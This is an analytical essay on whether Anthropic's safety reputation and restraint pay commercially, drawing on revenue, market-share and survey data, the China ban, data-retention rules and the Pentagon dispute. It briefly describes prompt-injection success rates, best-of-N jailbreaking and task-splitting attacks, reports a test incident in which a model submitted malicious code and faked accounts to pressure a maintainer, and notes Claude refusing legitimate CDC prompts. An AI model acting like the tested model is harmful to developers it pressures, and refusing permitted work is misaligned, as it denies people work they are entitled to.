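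That gap matters to the insurer. If 1,000 fraudsters each sent one hostile document, about 50 would succeed against the best of those models and about 125 against the others. Fifty is still far too many for an agent that can make payments unsupervised, so the insurer would need other controls whichever model it bought, but better resistance lets the insurer give the agent more work. In Anthropic's sales sheet, the delivery company DoorDash says Claude's ability to limit hallucinations, prompt injection and abusive language helped halve the time it took to build a customer service system.

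Safety research that makes Claude harder to trick helps Anthropic commercially, and Anthropic gives up no sales by doing it. A company that didn't sincerely care about safety would do the same work, and Anthropic's rivals do it too.

### How much businesses buy

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the $1.16 billion that Franzen gives for the same months of 2025. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) cites an amended version of the prospectus that puts revenue at $4.72 billion in the first quarter and $11.56 billion in the second. Growth then slowed in the third quarter.

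Anthropic reported these numbers itself, but they are more trustworthy than most company-reported numbers because it can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a prospectus. They still need to be adjusted for resales. When a cloud company such as Amazon resells Claude, Anthropic counts everything the final customer pays as revenue, including the reseller's share, according to Rolfes (2026) in *Anthropic*, an analyst note for the financial data company PitchBook.

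The customer counts also come from Anthropic. It told Kahn in late 2025 that it had more than 300,000 business customers, and that the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in a year. By June 2026, according to Rolfes, more than 1,000 were paying over $1 million a year, about twice as many as two months earlier.

Estimates of market share are less certain, partly because the best-known ones come from investors. Menlo owns part of Anthropic. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that owns part of OpenAI. They disclose this stake and say their sample was not random. They also quote Yipit, a data provider with a panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies.

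Ramp, an American company that sells expense-management software, counts card and invoice payments by more than 85,000 businesses, so its figures don't depend on what buyers remember or want to say. But its customers are more likely than the average business to be start-ups or enthusiastic users of technology. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's results for October.

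| Source and date | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | Share of AI work in live use, weighted by scale | 32% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of 100 very large companies with its models in live use | 44% | 78% |
| Yipit panel, quoted by Wang and colleagues | Share of about 1,000 medium and large companies using it | near 55% | around 85% |
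| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of US businesses on Ramp that pay it | 44.8% | 40.6% |

In each investor's survey, the company that investor had backed came out ahead. This looks suspicious, but the surveys also covered different buyers and measured different things. Menlo asked people who build AI applications how they divide their work between models. Andreessen Horowitz asked large corporations which models they use at all, and left out the coding start-ups that buy a lot from Anthropic. The much larger Yipit panel also showed OpenAI well ahead in the number of companies using it.

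OpenAI disputed Menlo's figures and told Kahn that it had more than a million business customers. But figures that both companies gave investors in the summer of 2025 support part of Menlo's account. Anthropic reported $3.1 billion from its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products, while OpenAI reported $2.9 billion from its own.

All of these sources agree that Anthropic was gaining customers. Ramp's data show this most clearly because they track the same kind of payment each month. About one in 25 businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in early 2025. The share rose to 24.4% by February 2026 and 34.4% in April. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that the April figure put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI for the first time. The whole market was also growing. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in December that companies spent $37 billion on generative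 AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024.

### What buyers give as their reasons

The best survey evidence for Anthropic's claim comes from Menlo, which found in 2024 that organisations changing to a new language model most often gave "security and safety considerations" as a reason (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). The programmer Willison (2024) quotes the passage on his blog.

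This result is weak evidence for Anthropic's supporters. Menlo put security and safety in a single category, which could include anything from keeping records confidential to avoiding offensive answers. A corporate software buyer would most naturally take "security" to mean data protection and resistance to hackers. The question also covered switches to any new model, not only to Claude. And the top four reasons were within five percentage points of one another, so a different sample could easily change their order.

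The same passage from Menlo contains a rival explanation, that companies choose Claude for its performance. Anthropic's share of the enterprise market doubled from 12% to 24% in 2024, and Menlo says some companies moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. In its 2025 survey, Menlo concluded that buyers choose mainly on performance and will pay for it. Within a month of Claude 4 Sonnet's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted it.

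Wang and colleagues heard much the same from executives. Those who used Claude for software development and data analysis said rapid gains in capability had persuaded them. To the researchers' surprise, executives also cited data security as a reason to prefer closed models, whose developers keep them private, to open ones that anyone can download. OpenAI's models are closed too, so that preference doesn't explain why a company would choose Anthropic over OpenAI.

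Surveys like these could still understate the importance of safety. If every supplier on the insurer's shortlist has passed the security review, the insurer will choose among them on performance and later give that as its reason, even though it might have rejected a supplier it thought reckless. A reputation for care could then be necessary for making the shortlist without ever appearing as the deciding factor. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI offers a weak test of this idea, since few people would call caution its main selling point. According to Kharazian, 6.3% of businesses on Ramp paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 points in a month, the fastest growth of any AI company. At least some businesses evidently don't require a reputation like Anthropic's.

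Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, also argues that performance alone doesn't explain Anthropic's sales. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, written in early 2026, he notes that OpenAI's coding tool Codex was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code and cost less. Anthropic also lacked the computing power to meet demand for Claude and had to limit customers' usage. Yet it was winning about 70% of the businesses that were buying AI for the first time and choosing between the two companies. Kharazian suggested that Claude had become "cool", partly because people disliked OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense and noticed that Anthropic had behaved differently.

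If Kharazian is right, a visible act of restraint brought in business customers. The timing fits, but only loosely. Anthropic's share on Ramp rose by 4.9 points in February and then, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, by 6.3 points in March, after the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The extra 1.4 points might reflect admiration for Anthropic's stand, or might equally reflect the normal acceleration of a popular product, since February had already set a record. Kharazian presented his idea as a guess, and his evidence included two people who are not enterprise customers, a pop star and a senator who had started using Claude.

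### The case that coding won the customers

The simplest alternative explanation is that companies bought Claude because it was better at writing software. Menlo estimated in 2025 that Claude had 42% of the market for AI-written code, compared with 21% for OpenAI. Kahn gave safety a good deal of credit for Anthropic's success, but wrote that the company was winning customers largely because Claude did better at tasks businesses care about. The design company Figma built most of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, but chose Claude for a product that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude was consistently good at code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some of its office software to Claude after finding that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better.

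Spending patterns also support this explanation. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. SaaStr, citing the prospectus, reports that Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent roughly 20 times as much.

About 1% of the businesses on Ramp account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and Kharazian describes them as mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. A safety reputation would have to influence these companies to bring in much money, because even a large number of cautious customers, such as hospitals, would add little revenue if each spent only a little.

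Safety-minded buyers should be most common where mistakes and leaks do the most damage. In March 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI among businesses on Ramp in software, finance and professional services. Finance fits the safety explanation fairly well, but these were also the three sectors that used AI most, and OpenAI still led in every other sector, presumably including health care. Among companies with venture capital, 66% paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. These companies tend to take risks and write a lot of software, so coding explains their choice better than caution does.

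Anthropic's safety reputation also can't by itself explain when customers arrived. The company had presented itself as the careful one since 2021, but its big gains in the enterprise market began only when its product improved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Its growth slowed when its models lost ground to rivals in the summer of 2026.

The two explanations overlap, since some of what makes Claude good at coding may come from work that Anthropic counts as safety. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, said in the sales sheet that Claude stood out in its tests for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors", as well as for accurate code. When an AI coding agent falsely reports that it ran a test, that is both a safety problem and a failure at the job. The executive at nCino also said that the combination of safety and performance had impressed the company. Safety might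 have given Anthropic an advantage once its models were good enough to compete, even though it couldn't sell a weaker model.

Even a small effect on sales could be worth a lot at Anthropic's size. Rolfes estimates from Anthropic's computing bills that the company kept about 29 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for computing in the first quarter of 2026, and about 44 cents in the second. That comes to roughly $6.5 billion for the half-year. If 2% of sales depended on Anthropic's safety reputation, it was worth about $130 million over those six months, which might well cover the cost of a content filter or a research team.

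Suppose, by contrast, that withholding a leading model costs Anthropic $2 billion over six months, after computing costs. The decision would break even only if about 30% of everything the company earned after computing costs came from customers rewarding its restraint. None of the surveys or spending data suggests an effect near that size. Restraint is also only one source of Anthropic's safety reputation, along with its privacy rules and Claude's reliability, so even the $130 million would overstate what restraint alone brings in.

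### Evidence from other markets

Nobody has run an experiment in which some buyers learn about an AI company's restraint and others don't. Economists have studied similar questions in other markets, where buyers reward sellers for good conduct that has little to do with the product.

In *Charity as a Substitute for Reputation*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2012) compared eBay listings in which the same seller offered the same product with and without a promise to give part of the price to charity, so differences between sellers or products could not explain the results. Buyers responded better to the listings with donations, and most of the benefit went to sellers with little history on eBay. Sellers who gave a lot to charity also received fewer complaints.

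Newer sellers benefited more from donating, which suggests that buyers took the donation as a sign of honesty when they had little else to go on. If buyers had simply liked the charities, well-known sellers should have benefited just as much. The complaints suggest that buyers were right to see donating as a sign of honesty. This is some support for the idea that visible caution about catastrophes could reassure a buyer who can't inspect how Anthropic handles data.

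Flammer (2018), in *Competing for Government Procurement Contracts*, found that companies with stronger records on social responsibility won more US federal contracts. The relationship was stronger for complex contracts, in more competitive industries, and when the company and the government had only recently begun working together. Flammer concludes that social responsibility works partly as a signal to a buyer who can't easily judge a supplier. The comparison with Anthropic is reasonable because AI is complex and the competition is intense.

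In both markets, good conduct helped most when the buyer knew little about the seller. Anthropic's reputation for care was therefore probably most useful around 2023, when the company was little known and few businesses had used Claude. By late 2026 a buyer could run a trial in an afternoon or ask one of Anthropic's hundreds of thousands of customers. The reputation is probably worth less per customer now than in 2023, even though Anthropic has far more customers.

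Talking about safety could also put buyers off. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that airlines stopped using the word "safety" in advertisements because it reminded people of crashes. By the 1930s they were avoiding pictures of mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am still advertised its security during the 1980s, amid hijackings and bomb threats. In 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert whom Gioino cites says the bombing finally convinced the industry to give up the word.

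Gioino thinks Amodei is making the same mistake. One of Anthropic's television advertisements opened with a burning house and then showed rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had taken it for satire.

This is a plausible account of how nervous consumers react, though it relies on history and anecdote rather than sales data. It is much less convincing for enterprise customers, as Gioino more or less accepts when she writes that engineers, investors and enterprise buyers saw Anthropic's warnings as diligence. An insurer's security team is paid to think about the kind of danger that an airline passenger would rather ignore. The advertisement could still hurt Anthropic indirectly by making the public more hostile to AI, but that would hurt its competitors too.

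### Whether bad news drives customers away

If customers pay for a safety reputation, Anthropic should lose some of them when that reputation suffers. Two incidents that became widely known in autumn 2026 might have shown this.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described one incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards against hacking, and it says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

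The other was a breach of Anthropic's own business systems. eSecurity Planet reported in October that researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, had used AI agents to get in through another company's software in under 12 hours, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the danger. The insurer's security team would worry more about this incident than the first, because it bears directly on the questionnaire.

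No one appears to have measured whether Anthropic lost any customers over either incident. The share of businesses on Ramp paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in October, while OpenAI's share did not change. Spending on Anthropic's models grew by only 0.5%, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's, but differences in price or model quality could easily account for a gap that small. Anthropic had also gained customers in April, when outages and usage limits were frustrating daily Claude users, so businesses seem willing to tolerate a fair amount of trouble from a product they find useful.

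But the October figures can't rule out a loss. Ramp counts a business as a customer if it pays anything, so one that halved its use of Claude would still count, and companies with annual contracts may not decide until 2027. Losing 100 of Ramp's 85,000 businesses would lower Anthropic's share by only about 0.1 points, too little to notice in a month when it rose by 1.1. The loss of a few large customers would be even harder to see. If ten of the 850 or so heaviest spenders had left, the share would have fallen by about 0.01 points, even though ten businesses of that size account for almost 1% of what Ramp's customers spend on Anthropic and OpenAI.

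## Sales that restraint has cost

Anthropic's customers mostly seem to tolerate bad news about its safety, but some have had trouble with its precautions. Since September 2025 the company has stopped selling to Chinese-owned businesses, insisted on keeping data that some customers wanted deleted, and refused terms that the US military demanded. In each case there is some evidence of what Anthropic expected to lose, which is a better guide to its motives than what it actually lost. The delay to its next training run, which it announced in November 2026, is too recent to have affected sales.

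### Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but Chinese companies could buy it through subsidiaries in other countries. On 5 September 2025 it announced that it would stop serving any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country where Anthropic doesn't do business. It argued that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to advance China's military or its AI industry.

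When Anthropic imposed the ban, one of its executives told the Financial Times that it would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Dario Amodei put the loss at "several hundred million dollars" in a public statement on 26 February 2026. The executive's figure is better evidence because it dates from the decision, while Amodei gave his during an argument with the Pentagon, when he wanted to show that his company had put American interests first. Neither explained how Anthropic had arrived at its estimate or what period it covered.

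If the ban was going to cost $200 million a year, Anthropic was giving up about 3.6% of its sales, based on its revenue of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The cost may since have become much larger. Quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold over the following year, and if sales to Chinese-owned companies had kept pace, they would have reached roughly $2.4 billion a year. They probably wouldn't have grown that fast, since those companies can also buy cheap Chinese models. Anthropic also couldn't count on such growth when it decided on the ban, so $200 million better measures what it was prepared to lose.

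Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the ban, such as preventing distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. A customer that pays Anthropic $10 million and uses Claude to build a cheaper competitor could easily cost it more than that. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But distillation explains only part of the decision, because most Chinese-owned customers presumably weren't building language models, and the ban can't stop customers who lie about their identity.

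Anthropic may also have hoped to please Washington. In July 2025 the Department of Defense had awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit against the government. In August it had agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Turning away Chinese customers could have helped it win more of this work, so an insincere company might have expected to recover much of the loss.

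If Anthropic hoped the ban would win goodwill in Washington, it gained very little, because the government declared the company a supply-chain risk less than six months later. There is also no sign that businesses elsewhere chose Claude because of the ban. Anthropic probably did sacrifice a few percent of its revenue, though some of its reasons had more to do with competition and geopolitics than with safety.

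### Keeping customers' data

Many businesses buy AI on terms called zero data retention, under which the supplier keeps no record of their prompts or the model's answers. This is a stronger promise than not training on their data, because thieves and courts can't obtain records that don't exist. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in 2025 the court in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said this did not affect its zero-retention customers, because it had never held their data.

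On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering these terms for its most powerful models. Anyone using Claude Fable 5 had to let the company keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Fable 5 has extra safeguards but the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests.

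One such attack is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will get through. If each version has a 1% chance, a person who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that checks each request and then deletes it may block nearly all of these requests without revealing that they came from the same person.

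Other attackers can split a harmful task into parts that look innocent. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of somebody who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Plenty of honest security staff ask either question. Asking both is more suspicious, but a supplier can notice the combination only if it still has the first conversation when the second takes place.

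Anthropic promised that its employees would read a conversation only if its systems had flagged potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers would read these conversations using tools that prevented copying, and a log they couldn't alter would record each access. These safeguards didn't satisfy everyone, and the DeepLearning.AI article notes that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years under its general policy and that the company itself decides what to flag.

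Businesses also had practical objections, which Anthropic later set out in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its own customers and amend their contracts. Some rules also restrict who may see legally privileged documents or drug safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not usually be allowed to see them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* raised the further worry that the government might be able to see data that Anthropic held for safety monitoring.

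Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed the tests' secret questions.

Anthropic expected some of this. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, it predicted that retention would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and would create "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The report is useful evidence, but Anthropic published it two months after the rule took effect, when it must already have heard complaints, and people who read risk reports are the most likely to admire a company for making a sacrifice. Axios quotes no dollar figure from the report.

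How much money Anthropic gave up also depends on what it would otherwise have done. Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards allowed it to share the model's abilities more broadly. If it would otherwise have limited the model to approved partners, as it did with Mythos 5, then releasing Fable with a retention rule made it money. The rule cost it money only compared with a release on the old terms. Retention also helped some customers, because criminals sometimes steal a company's login details and run attacks through its account.

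OpenAI did not follow, and in August it promised zero retention for its most capable models and previewed a system for spotting misuse across many requests without its staff reading them. News leaked the next day that Anthropic was about to soften its own rule. Anthropic says it designed the replacement with more than 100 customers, which must have taken more than a day, so OpenAI's offer probably affected the timing at most.

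### Storage under the customer's control

Anthropic announced the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company saying it was responding to customers' feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards". So it was openly changing a safety measure to address commercial complaints.

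Under the new system, a health insurer could store its prompts and Claude's answers in its own Amazon account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to build cyber or biological weapons. It sends any alert to the insurer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing extra, though the insurer pays Amazon for the storage.

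The banks that helped design the safeguards seem pleased with them. One customer Anthropic quoted was Munish Kumar Sharma, who runs information security at Wells Fargo, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. He said the bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them". Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but it had consulted every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, so it probably built something they wanted.

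The arrangement may protect the public slightly less well, because if the customer itself is misusing Claude, the alert goes to the people responsible. It should still work when a criminal has stolen the insurer's login, since the insurer will want to stop him. Anthropic also still runs filters on all requests as they arrive, and large banks are unlikely to be planning cyberattacks. The DeepLearning.AI article raises a different concern, that Anthropic's software must still unlock and read the data wherever the customer stores it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how this would work or published an independent audit.

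The system was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention in the meantime. The exception covers a customer's own internal business applications, and by November it included the newest model, Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Covered Models*). That month, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

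The new storage system is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because a sincere company and an insincere one would both prefer a cheaper way to get roughly the same protection. The temporary exception is stronger evidence, because Anthropic accepted some extra risk to keep customers' business. In August it had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks", but within weeks it stopped requiring it for some customers, after holding to the strict rule for 12 weeks. Those customers were probably among the least dangerous.

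### The slowdown in the third quarter

Anthropic's growth slowed from July to September 2026, and the retention rule was in force for two of those three months. In October the company told investors that revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). The amended prospectus raised the figures to $17 billion and 47%. Revenue had grown by 144% from April to June.

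Besides data retention, Mowshowitz blames the strength of OpenAI's Astra and the unpopularity of Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Some observers claim that customers use less AI in the third quarter anyway. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Slower revenue growth gives a sense of how much data retention could have cost Anthropic. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. Had it risen by $6.8 billion again, third-quarter revenue would have been $1.4 billion higher. Price cuts and discounts account for $600 million of this gap, which leaves $800 million to split among the unpopular models, the stronger rival, the time of year and data retention. Even if retention caused half of that, it would have cost Anthropic $400 million, or about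 2.4% of the quarter's revenue. This estimate is crude because growth rarely continues in equal steps and lower prices probably attracted some extra use.

The effect may have been smaller than that. The rule changed nothing for customers that already let Anthropic keep their data, and the others could keep using older Claude models with zero retention. Anthropic therefore lost only the extra that those customers would have spent on Fable, unless they took their work to a competitor. Ramp's customers also barely increased their spending on Anthropic in October, after it had relaxed the rule, so something else was probably holding spending back. But the businesses that objected most to retention were banks and other large regulated companies, which are not typical of Ramp's customers.

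Anthropic could settle much of this by comparing what its zero-retention customers and its other customers spent before and after 9 June. Outsiders don't have those records, so they can't say whether data retention cost the company $40 million or $400 million.

The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, though restraint had little to do with the change. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive computing power bought on short-term contracts, and it also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

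### The Pentagon's terms

The cost of the dispute with the Department of Defense is harder to estimate, because Anthropic lost business both when it turned down a customer and when the government then punished it.

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. At that stage it had little reason to expect to lose any business beyond the department's. Amodei offered to help the military switch suppliers if it wanted to.

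The risk became much greater on 24 February 2026. According to the district court, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses", or he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar the company from working with the department, anyone affiliated with it, or any other federal agency. Amodei publicly refused two days later. Anthropic may not have foreseen the retaliation when it first held out, but Hegseth had explicitly warned it by the time it gave its final answer.

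Amodei could still have doubted that Hegseth would apply the label. The government had historically used it against companies tied to foreign adversaries, and at the same meeting Hegseth also threatened almost the opposite, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. But even a doubtful threat matters if the possible loss is large enough. If Amodei saw a one in four chance that Hegseth would apply the label, and expected that to cost $2 billion, the threat added $500 million to the expected cost of refusing.

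On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic sued on 9 March. Its executives described the damage in sworn declarations, which Reuters summarised in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The last column below separates business Anthropic would probably have lost just by refusing the terms from business it lost, or risked losing, because of the punishment.

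| Business affected | Amount | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | More than $150 million a year | Refusing the terms |
| All public-sector business expected in 2026 | More than $500 million a year | Both |
| Sales to defence contractors and others that depend on the department | 50% to 100% of revenue | Retaliation |
| A partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million in expected sales | Retaliation |
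| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Retaliation |
| A paused contract | $15 million | Retaliation |
| A financial technology customer's contract | Cut from $10 million to $5 million | Retaliation |
| The whole company's revenue in 2026 | Lower by "multiple billions of dollars" | Mostly retaliation |

Anthropic had a reason to stress the harm, because it wanted the court to suspend the government's measures, and a company asking for that usually has to show that it will suffer damage that money can't repair later. The executives were under oath, so their statements about particular contracts are probably accurate, but their forecasts are less reliable. The chief financial officer's estimate of multiple billions depended on how many customers would take the broadest view of what the government had forbidden, which nobody knew in March.

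The deals in the table add up to about $300 million, but most of this was business Anthropic hoped to win. The clearest loss is the $5 million that the financial technology customer cut from its contract. The partner working for the Food and Drug Administration had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year before it replaced Claude with a competing model. Over 100 enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". That is a tiny share of its 300,000 business customers, though companies with military contracts tend to be large.

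On 27 August 2026, the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and had not shown that it would have taken the same action over the contract terms alone. On 4 March, the department's negotiator was still exchanging drafts with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here". Government lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public statements.

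If the court is right, Anthropic could have refused quietly and lost perhaps $150 million a year, and most of the further damage came from arguing in public. But Anthropic couldn't have won admirers with a refusal nobody heard about, so the publicity probably increased both the damage and the benefit.

### What happened to Anthropic's sales afterwards

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes "unprecedented demand" for Claude in the days after Hegseth's announcement, as people showed their support. CNBC reported that Claude had reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. But new users don't necessarily bring in much money. If 5% of them paid $20 a month, a million new users would be worth $12 million a year, and Anthropic would need 12.5 million new users to replace $150 million of military business.

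A competitor also took the work that Anthropic refused. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*, reports that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. OpenAI later admitted that its announcement had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said it was renegotiating some of the terms. It still had the department as a customer, though the publicity may have helped Anthropic.

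Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation, so the dispute is unlikely to have crippled the company, but it could still have cost Anthropic substantial sales. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 came to about $33 billion and was growing so fast that a loss of $2 billion would be easy to miss. Anthropic's later sales also can't show what a lasting ban would have cost, because the court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced them.

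The government remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports from about the same time. Having an unusually capable model evidently partly protected Anthropic from the consequences of its refusal, whereas a company with an ordinary product might have lost the government's business for good.

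Nolan reports that a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September, in a separate case Anthropic had brought there. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. A defence contractor therefore still can't be sure that relying on Claude is legally safe, even if the contractor sympathises with Anthropic's position.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might demand extra contractual protection. Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to keep shareholders from suing them later for hiding one, so the warning is not a forecast. But it shows that Anthropic's lawyers would not assume that opposing the Pentagon had improved the company's reputation with every customer.

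Current evidence indicates only that Anthropic's other business grew fast enough for the company to survive an expensive refusal. The refusal may eventually pay for itself if enough businesses buy Claude because they admire it. When Amodei gave his final answer in February, he had been threatened with losing far more than one contract and had no comparable assurance that new customers would make up for the loss.

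### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

Safeguards can also hinder customers whom Anthropic never meant to restrict. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but Claude may have refused them because work to stop a disease can require the same information that someone would need to spread it.

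Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. The district court found nothing to suggest that the agency was unhappy with the solution, and there is no sign that Anthropic lost the contract. The episode still caused Anthropic some trouble later, when government lawyers repeatedly brought it up in the supply-chain case.

A low overall refusal rate can hide a serious problem for a few customers. According to Forrester, when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it passed some questions about biology, chemistry and hacking to the less capable Opus 4.8 and told users this would happen in under 5% of sessions. If 100 customers used the model equally and the overall rate was 4%, the filter could interrupt every session at four virology laboratories and none at the other 96 customers, which would give those four good reason to buy from someone else.

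Anthropic can avoid losing some of these sales by checking who its customers are. It offers approved biology researchers Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards removed. But someone has to vet each applicant, and a small laboratory that can't wait may choose a competitor with looser filters.

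## Whether people accept less pay to work for a cause

If Anthropic's caution also lets it pay researchers less, the savings could make up for some of the sales it loses by being cautious. In economics, a compensating wage differential is the pay that workers give up for an attractive feature of a job, or the extra pay they demand for an unattractive one. Night work, for instance, often pays more than the same work by day.

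Suppose a researcher could earn $1 million a year at an ordinary AI company, but would consider working for a careful one worth an extra $100,000 a year. The researcher should then accept any offer above $900,000 from the careful company. More generally, a worker who values a mission at m dollars a year will accept up to m dollars a year less in pay.

An employer may save less than the full pay cut a candidate would accept to work for the cause, because it doesn't know that amount and candidates have no reason to reveal it. If two equally careful companies want the same researcher, they will bid against each other and the discount could disappear. The saving therefore depends on how much more careful a company seems than the next best employer.

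The discount also tends to shrink as a company grows. Imagine 100 suitable candidates who could all earn $1 million a year elsewhere. Twenty value the mission at $200,000 a year, thirty at $100,000 and the rest at nothing. If the company has to pay everyone the same, it can hire 20 people at $800,000 each, but it needs to pay $900,000 each to hire 50 and $1 million each to hire any more. Negotiating separately with each candidate would preserve some of the saving, but could annoy colleagues who compare salaries.

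### Workers who share the mission

Motivated workers may also need smaller bonuses, as Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak showed in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). In their model, an employer can't observe how hard someone works, so it pays a bonus if a project succeeds. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets personal satisfaction from success, and so will work hard for a smaller bonus.

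Suppose success is worth $800,000 to the employer. Effort gets steadily more unpleasant as it increases. The effort needed for a 40% chance of success is as unpleasant to the worker as losing $80,000, and the effort needed for a 50% chance is as unpleasant as losing $125,000. The basic salary is the same for everyone, and the employer chooses the bonus that leaves it best off.

| | Worker indifferent to the mission | Worker who values success at $200,000 |
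|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Chance of success | 40% | 50% |
| Employer's expected gain after the bonus | $160,000 | $250,000 |

The employer pays the motivated worker a smaller bonus than the indifferent one and still gets more effort. At a company with a different mission, the same person would be no better than the indifferent worker, so everyone gains when workers join employers whose goals they share. Anthropic's rivals can also attract people who believe in their goals, such as building powerful AI as fast as possible or giving their models away.

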